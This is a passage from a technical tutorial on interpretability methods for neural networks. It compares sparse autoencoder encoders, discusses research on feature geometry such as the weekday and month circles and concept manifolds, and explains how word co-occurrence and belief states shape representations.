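Each latent has a prototype wᵢ, a location in activation space, and its score is higher the nearer the activation is to it. Sparsemax then subtracts the same amount from every score and sets negative results to zero, with the amount chosen so that the remaining latents total 1. If the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.3 and 1.5, then with λ = 1 the latents are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With λ = 10, only the nearest prototype's latent is active, and with λ = 0.1 all three are. Training adjusts λ, but even with λ fixed, an activation close to one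 prototype may activate a single latent, while one in the middle of many prototypes activates many.

SpaDE is closer to an ordinary SAE than its formula suggests. Expanding the squared distance gives

−λ‖x − wᵢ‖² = 2λ wᵢ·x − λ‖wᵢ‖² − λ‖x‖²

The last term is the same for every latent, so sparsemax removes it, leaving a linear score with a bias that depends on the prototype's length. Hindupur and colleagues show that the encoder equals a ReLU encoder whose weights and biases change with the set of active latents. A latent's receptive field is a union of flat-sided pieces near its prototype, and the field's shape depends on where the neighbouring prototypes are.

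SpaDE also uses a different penalty, because its latents always sum to 1 and penalising their sum would have no effect. It weights each latent by the squared distance between its prototype and the activation, which pulls active prototypes towards the data and discourages the use of distant ones.

SpaDE assumes that activations of the same concept lie close together in Euclidean distance. Its weights must also sum to a fixed total, so a stronger feature cannot receive a larger weight unless other weights shrink. The SpaDE paper proves that any data made of ordinary sparse sums fits this form after rescaling, with an extra all-zero dictionary entry to take up the unused weight. That proof concerns the decoder and does not show that a distance-based encoder would find the right weights.

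| Encoder | Receptive field of one latent | What one latent per concept requires | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary around each concept | Varies |
| JumpReLU | Half-space | A flat boundary around each concept | Varies |
| TopK without separate biases | Wedges from a common point | Separation by angle, similar dimensions | At most k |
| SpaDE | Flat-sided pieces near a prototype | Separation by distance | Varies |

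### Testing the predictions

Hindupur and colleagues tested all four encoders on two synthetic datasets and two trained networks. They scored each latent against each concept with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of inputs activating the latent that belong to the concept, and recall is the share of the concept's inputs that activate the latent.

**Separability.** The first dataset has six clusters of points in a plane, with centres 60 degrees apart and alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. The three far centres form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the near centres lie inside it. Any half-plane that contains a near centre therefore also contains at least one far centre.

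ReLU and JumpReLU reached an F1 of 1 on a far cluster but at most 0.5 on a near one. The geometry explains most of this gap. A half-plane that covers the near cluster and both neighbouring far clusters has a precision of one third and a recall of 1, so its F1 is exactly 0.5. A better-placed half-plane would include only one far cluster and score about 0.67, so these SAEs did slightly worse than their functional form allows. SpaDE's best latents scored 1 on both clusters, though SpaDE split one of the six clusters in two.

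TopK should have done well because the clusters are well separated by angle, but its scores were mediocre on both. One possible reason is that the smallest k in the experiment was 4, so several latents had to share each point in a two-dimensional space. A receptive-field analysis shows what an encoder can represent, but training may produce something else.

Reconstruction error did not reveal any of these failures. When many latents were active, all four SAEs had similar errors, and TopK had the lowest. The paper attributes TopK's low error to a solution in which two latents act as perpendicular axes for all the data. This solution reconstructs the data accurately but does not reveal the six clusters.

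**Intrinsic dimension.** The second dataset has five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with intrinsic dimensions of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126. All have the same total variance, so differences in scale don't make some easier to reconstruct than others. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's intrinsic dimension, at around k = 8 for the 6-dimensional cluster and above k = 126 for the 126-dimensional one. A value of k chosen for the low-dimensional clusters would therefore give poor reconstructions of the high-dimensional ones. The other three encoders used more latents for higher-dimensional clusters and explained more than 80% of the variance in nearly all of the clusters. With one choice of settings, SpaDE's average number of active latents almost equalled each cluster's intrinsic dimension.

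**A formal language.** Hindupur and colleagues then trained a two-layer transformer on sentences from an artificial grammar resembling English, and fitted SAEs with 256 latents to its 128-dimensional activations. The concepts were parts of speech, which had different intrinsic dimensions, and TopK needed a different k for each to bring the error below 5%. SpaDE's best latents had F1 scores of 1. ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower, and their scores peaked at a different level of sparsity for each part of speech. The other encoders had an advantage, because their reported results were the best from a range of settings, while SpaDE used settings carried over from the synthetic data.

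The last experiment used DINOv2, an image model from Meta, on ten classes of photographs with about 1,500 images each. SpaDE had the highest F1 scores on every class and reached 1 on a few, including tench (a fish) and French horn. In the other three SAEs, many latents were active together across classes, while in SpaDE this was limited to certain pairs. Some SpaDE latents responded to parts of objects, such as fins or dogs' ears. However, each SAE had only 200 latents, fewer than the 768 dimensions of the activations, so these results may not carry over to the much wider SAEs used for language models.

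The synthetic results confirm the analysis, but they are weak evidence that SpaDE is a better tool, because the data was built around the two properties SpaDE was designed to handle. The trained networks are a fairer test, but there too every input belonged to exactly one concept, since a word has one part of speech in this grammar and a photograph has one class. "Projecting Assumptions" lists this focus on mutually exclusive concepts as a limitation. It says its argument about assumptions should hold for overlapping concepts, though the pattern of latents that are active together may differ. It does not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE, and it warns that SpaDE may produce overly specialised latents if it is too sparse, that distance may fail to separate some concepts, and that other properties of the data may matter more.

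The restriction to exclusive concepts is a serious limitation for language models if their activations combine many features, as the superposition hypothesis implies. Such an activation may not be near any prototype that represents a single feature.

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested SpaDE on concepts that do overlap. They generated sentences that each had a voice, a tense, a sentiment and a subject area, and fitted several kinds of SAE to two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they found the latent that correlated with it most strongly. TopK did well on this measure, as did a variant trained on the differences between pairs of activations, but SpaDE did not stand out. Its scores did stay steady as the correlation between two concepts in the training data rose to 0.5. A classifier generally needed about ten latents to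 recover a concept fully, so none of the SAEs achieved the ideal of one latent per concept. Lubana is an author of both papers, so the later one was probably not designed to make SpaDE look bad.

Sparsemax has since appeared in other designs. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports that an SAE with sparsemax had the most interpretable latents on most of its measures for images. The SAE's failures include separate latents for "baby", "cute girl" and "playing girl" that respond to similar parts of a picture. This resembles the overspecialisation that Hindupur and colleagues warned about.

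### What the loss function favours

The encoder limits which latents are possible, and the loss function determines which of them training favors. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) studies the loss function separately by removing the encoder, so that latents can take any non-negative values. It keeps the squared error and the penalty on the sum of the latents, then derives conditions that a dictionary must meet if no small change can lower the loss.

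One condition concerns pairs of latents, A and B. Let u be B's value divided by its average over the data, and let θ be the angle between the dictionary directions of A and B. Then 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest values of u on the inputs where A is inactive. This quantity is 0 for identical directions, 1 for perpendicular ones and 2 for opposite ones. If B is active on 1% of inputs, always at the same strength, then u is 100 when B is active and 0 otherwise. If the inputs where A is inactive include some where B is active and some where it isn't, u ranges from 0 to 100 on those inputs, and the pair meets the condition at any angle.

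Hierarchical features do not meet this condition. Suppose that A is a latent for dogs and B a latent for Labradors. Whenever A is inactive, B is inactive too, so u is always 0 and the two latents would need identical directions. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both. It can split the dog latent into breeds (feature splitting) or keep a dog latent that is inactive for Labradors (feature absorption). In one case of absorption, a latent for words that start with S was inactive for the word "short", which had its own latent.

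A ReLU encoder could have one latent for dogs and another for Labradors, because one half-space can lie inside another, but the loss function discourages this. So when a larger SAE has several narrow latents and no broad one, the missing broad latent is poor evidence that the network lacks the broad concept.

Omitting a latent can also distort the ones that remain. If the dictionary has a latent for dogs but none for Labradors, an optimal dog latent must include some of the Labrador direction, even when the two directions are perpendicular in the network. Its dictionary column then differs from the direction the network uses for dogs.

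Dorrell offers a similar explanation for pairs of latents that point in opposite directions. Other researchers had found such pairs in Gemma 2, a Google language model, where each latent was active on 10% to 50% of inputs. For a single quantity that varies along a line, Dorrell shows that the best dictionary uses one latent if the quantity is at its minimum on more than half of the data, and two opposed latents otherwise. Such a pair may therefore represent one variable that the SAE had to split because latents cannot be negative. The pairs disappear when the SAE allows negative latents.

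The loss also rewards further splitting as the dictionary grows. If an activation uses two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing in the direction of their sum can reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total latent activation. With unlimited latents, there is an optimal dictionary in which every ray of data from the decoder's constant vector has its own latent. Activations within a distance λ of that vector need no latent. This generalises the penalty's preference for one latent per day in the weekday example. The number of latents for a topic may therefore reflect the size of the dictionary and the variety of the text.

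Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, fitted to layer 8 of GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used for training, none of the 14 million pairs among the 3,700 most active latents violated it. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a hierarchical pair passes if the narrow latent is active even once without the broad one. Applying the same SAE to other layers gave 146 violations at layer 4, 22 at layer 6, three at layer 10, and none at layers 7 and 9. French, German and computer code also produced violations. These failures may be more useful than the passes, as an easy way to detect that someone is using an SAE on data it does not fit.

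The theory's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can meet them and still be poor. They also come from a penalty on the sum of the latents, which TopK does not have, and they don't account for the encoder. Dorrell suggests applying the same approach to specific encoders, which would combine the two kinds of analysis.

### Questions to ask about a new method

Most of these assumptions can be found by reading a method's equations, before fitting anything:

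- On which activations is a given part active? Write the condition as an inequality and draw it in two dimensions.
- Does that region depend on the length of the activation, its direction or its distance from some point? Check the biases as well as the activation function.
- Can the number of active parts change from one input to another?
- Can the encoder compute the decomposition you hope to find, or could only the decoder use it?
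- If two decompositions reconstruct the data equally well, which has the lower penalty?
- What happens when two concepts occur together, or when one is a special case of the other?
- How would the parts change if the dictionary were ten times larger?
- Did the authors test the method on data that break its assumptions, or only on data that suit it?

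## Looking for feature geometry before choosing a form

A method's equations show which arrangements of concepts it can represent, but not how a particular network arranges them. Researchers can look for evidence of the network's arrangement, or feature geometry, before choosing a form. Most of the evidence so far comes from the latents of existing SAEs, which is a problem because those latents already reflect one choice of form.

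### Evidence that placement matters

*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (Mendel, 2024) argues that it matters which feature directions overlap. Under the superposition hypothesis it shouldn't, since directions overlap only because the space is too small. Mendel imagines a researcher who has an SAE with perfect reconstruction and an accurate description of every latent. Using only the descriptions, a second researcher could build a substitute activation space in which the same features are active on the same texts but point in random, nearly perpendicular directions. Mendel thinks this substitute would be much less usable to a model. Sharing the dictionary too would fix this, but nobody understands such a large table of numbers, so it would not count as an explanation. As a compromise, the first researcher could also list the correlations between features. Scherlis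 objects, in a comment on the post, that a full list would contain nearly everything of interest, since the dot products between all pairs of directions determine the directions up to a rotation of the whole space.

Mendel's main evidence is that the weekdays form a circle in calendar order. The order is more important than the directions being similar or lying in a plane. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and reflections, so a random arrangement would have a 1 in 360 chance of matching the calendar. For twelve months, the chance is about 1 in 20 million.

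He also cites feature splitting and maps made with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions while keeping neighbours together as far as possible. On these maps, latents with related meanings appear near each other.

Maps like this can distort distances, so Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, measured the pattern directly. They took an SAE with about 16,000 latents from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and recorded which latents were active within the same 256 tokens. They grouped the latents once by how often they occurred together and once by direction. The two groupings agreed more than they did with shuffled labels, by 954 standard deviations. A classifier could also predict a latent's co-occurrence group from its direction, and did so better than one given random directions, by 74 standard deviations. One group was active mostly on code and mathematics.

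These numbers rule out random placement, but they don't measure how strong the relationship is. The SAE may also have created part of it, since Dorrell's analysis shows that leaving out one latent can change the directions of others. Li and colleagues also found that the latents' directions were concentrated in a few dimensions much more than the activations were, and they could not explain why.

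Their search for smaller structures had mixed results. If analogies were exact, "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" would form a parallelogram. The first search for such shapes among the latents found mostly noise. The team traced part of the problem to word length, which distorted the parallelogram linking Switzerland and Austria to their capitals in the activations of an early layer. Removing irrelevant directions made the shapes much clearer. However, we should expect some improvement, because the technique they used looks for directions in which examples with the same label lie close together.

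### Finding circles among the latents

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle with a search that did not require them to name a concept in advance:

1. **Cluster the latents.** They measured the cosine similarity between dictionary directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and grouped similar latents. For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 latents into 1,000 clusters. The Mistral 7B SAE had 65,536 latents, too many for the same algorithm, so they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, cut links with a similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected set as a cluster.
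2. **Rebuild activations from one cluster.** They ran activations through the SAE and set every latent outside the cluster to zero. They skipped activations for which no latent in the cluster was active.
3. **Plot the result.** They computed the principal components of the rebuilt points, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the points vary along them, and plotted the points on pairs of the leading components.

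The first step works because the sparsity penalty leads an SAE to cover a circle with many latents. In the weekday example, neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62, so links between neighbours join all the days into one cluster, even though Monday and Thursday point in nearly opposite directions. The three directions in the alternative dictionary have similarities of −0.5, so they would not be grouped together. The search therefore finds a flat circle only if the SAE covers it with about six or more latents.

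Engels and colleagues first tried the method on synthetic data with two circles in perpendicular planes. It recovered both almost exactly, but they had told the algorithm to form two clusters. In GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century. These usually appeared in the second and third components because the first measured the cluster's overall strength. The full shape was therefore closer to a cone. In Mistral, they found circles for days and months. The word "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. The search used no information about where those words belonged, so this is good evidence that the order reflects time.

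Such examples were rare. In a comment on Mendel's post, one of the paper's authors said the team had plotted 500 of the GPT-2 clusters, chosen for the similarity of their latents, and most were not obviously interesting. The team also looked at about 2,000 Mistral clusters, and only the days and months were clearly interesting. The author concluded that interesting geometry did not seem ubiquitous, at least for these models, SAEs and methods. The paper lists other possible reasons for finding so few examples, such as features with more than two dimensions, weak clustering, or shapes the researchers failed to interpret.

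To rely less on visual inspection, the team also used their two scores for reducibility. The first measures how well the points' horizontal positions predict their vertical positions as a plot is rotated through 1,000 angles, and takes the lowest value. A low score suggests that the feature consists of independent pieces. The second measures how many points fit within a single narrow band, and a high score suggests pieces that occur separately. When the team combined the scores, the GPT-2 circles for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 clusters. Another way of combining them moved months to 105th. The scores can therefore shorten a search, but someone still has to decide what the high-ranking clusters mean.

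### Testing whether the model uses the circles

A circle in a plot could be a side effect that later layers don't use. To test this, Engels and colleagues used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 month questions correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would give.

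For the two more capable models, the team fitted a linear map from the five leading components of the activations to a circle. They then moved the starting day to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer with activations from a prompt about the other day. The circle's plane therefore contained nearly all the information about the day that the model needed for this task.

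A repeat of the test in Mistral used the plane found by clustering SAE latents. At layer 8, the new answer beat the old one by 2.01 on the model's internal scoring scale, compared with 2.58 for the plane fitted directly to that layer's activations. But the SAE plane transferred better. Applied to layer 6, it gave a margin of 2.32, while the directly fitted plane from layer 8 had almost no effect. This suggests that clustering found something more stable than the direct fit did.

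Engels and colleagues also moved the representation to points off the circle, at many angles and distances from the centre. They concluded that Mistral computes the day from the angle. The result supports a two-dimensional part, but seven separate detectors, each responding to a range of angles, could produce the same pattern.

In another experiment, similar to Anthropic's question about midnight on Tuesday, the team gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday" and plotted them in the weekday plane. The early phrases lay closer to the previous day and the late ones closer to the next. The model can therefore represent times between days, even though the weekday names in ordinary text had formed separate clumps with nothing in between.

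### Do SAEs capture concept manifolds?

A circle is an example of a concept manifold, a set of activations along which a concept varies continuously. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) treats an activation as a sum of points from a few such manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, this description is the ordinary linear representation hypothesis.

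In their definition, an SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents S can rebuild every point x on it to within an error ε:

‖x − Σᵢ∈S zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε

Here zᵢ(x) is the value of latent i and Dᵢ is its dictionary direction. The group may contain at most k latents, where k is the dimension of the smallest flat space that holds the manifold. This can be larger than the manifold's intrinsic dimension. A circle and a helix both have intrinsic dimension 1, but k is 2 for the circle and 3 for the helix.

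The weekday circle shows why SAEs might fail to do this. Latents cannot be negative, so a circle around the origin generally needs three of them instead of two. Suppose the three directions are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and each latent equals ⅔(1 + Dᵢ·x). These latents rebuild the circle exactly, and a ReLU encoder can compute them if all three may be active together. But their activations sum to 2, while the activations sum to 1 if each day has its own latent. The three latents also stay active at 0.67 each when the text mentions no weekday, although their contributions cancel. A sparsity penalty therefore favours one latent per day over capture.

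Bhalla and colleagues describe two other ways for latents to cover a manifold, both of which they call tiling:

| | Size of the group | Latents active at one point | Active together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Small, at most k | The whole group | All pairs |
| Shattering | Large | One or very few | Almost no pairs |
| Dilution | Large | Several | Latents for nearby points |

All three can reconstruct the data well. There is also a proof that low reconstruction error guarantees capture, but its conditions are demanding. The dictionary must already contain k latents that span the right space, and for a circle no two directions in the dictionary may have a similarity above one third. But the Mistral clusters found by Engels and colleagues contain pairs with a similarity above 0.5. The proof also uses an idealised procedure to compute the latents, which a trained encoder may not match.

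**Synthetic shapes.** To test the three patterns, Bhalla and colleagues used circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They made six versions of each, placed all 48 in a 128-dimensional space, and created each data point by adding points from four of them. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, of which between 3 and 25 were active at once. For each shape, they selected the few dictionary directions that best explained its known contribution, removed all other latents and measured how much of that contribution remained.

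Capture was best with about four active latents. Unrelated shapes shared latents when fewer were active, and many redundant latents covered each shape when more were. The peak is better read as the best compromise among the SAEs tested. It can't represent full capture, because four of these shapes together have about ten dimensions on average, and four latents cannot span them. The right number of active latents also depended on the number of shapes in each data point, which nobody knows for a real network.

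For each of nine concepts, the team wrote or collected texts that varied in one respect, such as "Today it's 40 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. They then fitted five types of SAE to layer 19 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B. No SAE captured the manifolds compactly, because the explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents had passed the manifold's dimension, and even then it levelled off. When the concept was the year, most SAEs had some latents that were active every ten years, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. On the weekday circle, the receptive fields had the shapes that Hindupur and colleagues' analysis predicts, with angular boundaries for TopK and flat ones for ReLU.

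Bhalla and colleagues classify this as dilution. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the team works, gives the example of one latent labelled as cold weather and another as extreme heat. Each label is accurate for part of the range, but neither shows that the network represents temperature as a continuous quantity. Dilution could also explain why changing a single latent often has erratic effects, since the change may push the activation off the manifold instead of along it.

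Bhalla and colleagues describe manifolds as ubiquitous, but they chose concepts that vary continuously and found that the network represented them continuously. In the earlier search, Engels and colleagues sampled clusters without choosing concepts and rarely recognised a shape. Both results could be right if continuous concepts usually form manifolds but make up a small share of what an SAE finds. Five of the nine concepts were also lines or one-dimensional ranges, which differ less from ordinary directions than a circle does.

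### Recovering shapes from groups of latents

If a manifold is spread over many latents, a researcher has to find the group. Clustering by direction may fail, because latents that capture a manifold can be perpendicular, and latents for distant parts of it can point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of which latents are active together:

1. Record each latent as active (+1) or inactive (−1) on many inputs.
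2. Fit an Ising model, originally a model of magnets, in which the probability of a pattern s is proportional to exp(Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σᵢ hᵢsᵢ). The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is the direct link between two latents once the model has accounted for all the others.
3. Group latents with strong links, whether positive or negative.
4. Keep groups whose activity is concentrated in a few principal components, then plot the geometry of each.

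Negative links matter because of shattering. If each weekday has its own latent, the seven latents are never active together, so an ordinary measure of co-occurrence would show them as unrelated.

To compare measures, the team took the three best latents for each of three manifolds: colours, days and temperature. The groups separated most clearly under the Ising links and under a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Cosine similarity did not recover the groups. But the author who commented on Mendel's post had reported that cosine similarity worked and that Jaccard similarity, a measure of co-occurrence, produced no interesting clusters. The studies used different models and SAEs, and Jaccard similarity can't detect mutual exclusion. A test on nine latents is also too small to settle which measure is better.

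Mutual exclusion is also hard to detect when latents are rare. If two independent latents are each active on one token in 10,000, they should both be active on about one token in 100 million. Never seeing them together in a sample of 10 million tokens is therefore almost no evidence that they exclude each other.

On one of the Llama SAEs, the pipeline recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group the team had not been looking for, which represents degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues do not report what proportion of groups had a recognisable shape. They call this method unreliable because latents that respond to several things blur the links, and they recommend it only until better tools exist. Goodfire also doubts that grouping latents after training is the most efficient approach, and is developing architectures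 designed for manifolds.

### Familiar shapes

Researchers are most likely to notice shapes they already know. Mendel points out that the weekday and month circles lie in two dimensions, which makes them easy to plot, and that work on modular addition had prepared people to look for circles. He calls this a streetlight effect and expects more structure because of it, since the shapes that are hard to see remain undiscovered. But the same bias could lead a researcher to see a circle in an ambiguous plot. Another commenter noted that a two-dimensional view of a four-dimensional shape might look like a circle.

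One reply is that circles should be common. In group theory, rotations are the basic way to represent addition that wraps around, so networks may use circles whether or not anyone is looking for them. For example, GPT-2 represents positions in a text with vectors that form a helix, which looks like a circle from one end.

The order of the labels also provides a check that does not rely on visual judgment. Suppose a researcher views six pairs of components for the weekday cluster and would accept calendar order in any of them. If the order were random, the chance of at least one match would still be below 2%, and for months it would be negligible. This check only works for concepts with a known order, so it helps little with an unfamiliar shape. In that case, predicting where new inputs should fall, as with the phrases about early and late Monday, or changing the representation and checking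 the output is more convincing. Reporting the number of plots examined also helps readers judge how surprising a result is.

### Geometry inherited from the SAE

The other weakness is that the SAE may have shaped the geometry. An SAE with ten latents spreads them around a circle, while one with two latents uses both for every point on it, so the number and spacing of directions depend on dictionary size. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) show that manifolds can also distort a count of features. In one regime of their theoretical model, SAEs learn far fewer features than they have latents. Counting clusters or latents could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of how common each kind of structure is.

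Reconstructing activations, as Engels and colleagues did, is safer than plotting the dictionary directions, because accurate reconstructions have to stay close to the original points. Their best answer to the objection used new activations from Mistral that had not passed through the SAE. When they projected these activations into the plane they had found with the SAE, the days still formed a circle.

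Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs on the same manifolds. The SAEs' dictionary directions matched poorly, but their latents described very similar geometry on inputs from a given manifold. This suggests that the geometry does not depend much on the type of SAE. The evidence is weaker than it might seem, because any SAEs that accurately reconstruct the same points must preserve their arrangement. Comparing SAEs also can't reveal structure that all of them leave in the reconstruction error.

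### Measurements that avoid SAEs

The simplest alternative is to use labelled inputs, varying one concept in a fixed sentence, recording the activations and plotting their leading principal components. Keeping the rest of the sentence constant prevents other features from accounting for most of the variation. Both teams did this, and Engels and colleagues found circles in the top two components at many layers of Mistral and Llama.

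Bhalla and colleagues then averaged the activations for each value of a concept and moved the model's activations from one average to the neighbouring one. The probabilities of words such as "cold", "warm" and "hot" changed smoothly and predictably. Smoothness alone is weak evidence, since a small change to an activation usually has a small effect. Words becoming likely in the right order would be stronger evidence.

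A researcher who uses labelled inputs has to choose the concept and sometimes the shape. When Engels and colleagues fitted a map from five components to a circle, they specified where each day should go on the circle. If the averages for the seven days differed in all five dimensions, a linear map could explain, on average, five sixths of the variance even with the days placed in random order. A researcher should therefore repeat the fit with shuffled days. A circle that appears in the top two principal components without any fitting avoids this problem. However, principal components can also turn a simple range of values into an arch when only neighbouring values are similar.

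**Regression.** Leading components can miss a structure when something else varies more. Engels and colleagues saw no clear pattern for the answer day at the token just before the answer. They predicted the activations from the starting day and the number of days to add, with a separate term for each possible value, and subtracted the prediction. The answer days formed a circle in what remained. This method requires a good guess about what to subtract, but not about the shape of the remaining structure.

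**Local dimension.** A researcher can also estimate how many directions the activations vary in without assuming a shape. For example, they can count a point's neighbours within some radius, then double the radius and count again. The count should roughly double on a curve, quadruple on a surface and increase eightfold in a three-dimensional region. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that found hidden activations have an intrinsic dimension far below the number of neurons.

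These estimates depend on the radius. At small radii, noise adds dimensions, and at large radii, the count includes distant parts of a curved manifold. In ordinary text, the estimate also counts every other feature that varies near the point, so it works best on controlled sentences. It cannot distinguish a circle from a line, and it would miss the weekday circle if each day formed a tight clump, because the neighbours of a Monday activation would all be other Mondays.

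Even so, a rough estimate can help to choose a form. For example, if some concepts vary in two dimensions and others in twenty, that counts against TopK, whatever the concepts' shapes.

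## Deriving the expected structure from a theory

All of these measurements start from a trained network. A researcher with a theory of why networks arrange features as they do can instead calculate the expected arrangement and then check whether the network has it. The calculation may start from how often words occur together, what a predictor must track, or an assumption about how concepts combine.

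### Correlated words and the circle of months

In the usual picture of superposition, interference between features is only noise that a network should keep small and filter out. Elhage and colleagues reached this picture mainly by studying features that were rare and unrelated to one another. But in real text, words such as "December" and "Christmas" often occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) studies how such correlations change the way features are arranged.

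They used the same kind of small network as Elhage and colleagues, with a matrix W that compresses a list of features f into m numbers. Before the ReLU, its estimate of feature i is

‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the direction of feature i and bᵢ is its bias. The first term is the signal, and the sum is interference from the other features. If the features are independent, the sum carries no information about fᵢ, so the network does best to keep it small. Interference from correlated features is informative. For example, the word "December" makes "Christmas" more likely, so a positive dot product between their directions improves the reconstruction on average. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

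Without the ReLU, the best W projects the features onto their m leading principal components. For example, suppose that every text has a time of year, and that the value of each month, measured from its average, is the cosine of the angle between the month and that time. The twelve values then vary in only two dimensions. With m = 2, the best W places the months evenly around a circle, and the dot product of two months is one sixth of the cosine of the angle between them. For a text centred on January, the correct value for January is 1. January's own direction contributes 1/6, and the other eleven months contribute the remaining 5/6, including 0.125 each from February and December.

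This solution also needs smaller weights. The squared entries of W total 2, compared with about 12 if each month has its own direction of length one. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the circle, as does a small m.

Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve synthetic features with cyclic correlations. The ReLU network arranged the features in a circle when the number of dimensions, m, was small. From six dimensions upwards it switched to opposed pairs, one of the arrangements that Elhage and colleagues had found. With twelve dimensions, every feature had its own perpendicular direction. The same data can thus produce a circle, pairs or no structure, depending on how many dimensions the network has.

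To get realistic correlations, the team used Wikipedia text. Each data point recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, so the true features were known. "January" occurs more often with "December" and "February" than with "August", and the leading principal components of the twelve month columns already form a circle in the data, before any training. The month directions in a ReLU network with 1,000 dimensions formed the same circle. A decoder without a ReLU could recover the months from this network with an R² of 0.98, so the network hardly relied on filtering for them.

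Other words needed both mechanisms. When the input contained only the word "Beatles", the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, the R² for the word was above 0.5, and related words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false positive. With a threshold of 0.5, a linear decoder was good enough for the 522 most frequent words in an 800-dimensional network, and another 4,073 needed the ReLU.

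Mendel had argued that superposition does not explain which features overlap, and this theory offers an explanation. Researchers can also use it to predict, with little effort, how a network represents weekdays or months before examining it. They can count how often the words occur together and plot the principal components of the counts.

The theory also weakens the usual inference that a circle indicates a two-dimensional feature. The months form a circle in these networks even though they are twelve separate one-dimensional features by construction. A sensible arrangement also does not mean that the network represents each feature well. Words with an R² below 0.3 still clustered by topic, because the network had placed them near related words even though it could not tell them apart accurately.

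Correlations cannot explain every circle. In modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once in the data, so no number occurs with one partner more than another, but the network still forms circles. Prieto and colleagues therefore distinguish presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, from value-coding features, which hold a quantity such as a cosine or a coordinate. They trained a network to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another. A linear map fitted on some cities predicted the coordinates of the rest with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinates in the city embeddings reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, whereas removing only the coordinates reduced it to 22.4%.

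Value-coding is a problem for the deeper claim of the linear representation hypothesis, that a longer vector means a more intense feature. If a vector's length encodes the cosine of an angle, for example, doubling it gives a different angle or no valid angle, rather than a more intense version of the same feature.

To decide which kind of structure a network has, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the geometry matches the co-occurrence of the features. A mismatch points to something the network computes. A match is harder to interpret. For example, weekdays probably have cyclic correlations in most text, and Engels and colleagues showed that Mistral also uses the weekday circle to calculate. Correlations may have produced the circle, and later layers may then have come to use it.

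The evidence comes from networks that reconstruct their own input, whereas a language model predicts text it has not seen. A small transformer also formed the circle and the clusters, but its task was to list the words that had appeared so far, which is close to reconstruction. Because the circles were already known, the theory has so far explained existing observations better than it has predicted new ones.

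### Belief states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, started from prediction itself. They assume that a process with hidden states produces the text, and that the network predicts it almost as well as possible. Even someone who knew the process perfectly would have to work out from the text which state it was in. Their belief state is a list of probabilities η, one for each hidden state, and after each token x they should update it to

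η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that the process, when in state i, produces x and moves to state j. The vector **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random digit. It has three states, named here after the digit that comes next: Zero, One and Random. Before any digits appear, each state has a probability of 1/3. Suppose that the first digit is 0. If the process was in Zero, it produced the 0 for certain and is now in One, which contributes 1/3. If it was in Random, it produced the 0 with probability 1/2 and is now in Zero, which contributes 1/6. It can't have been in One. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Zero. The same calculation gives the other rows:

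| Digits so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

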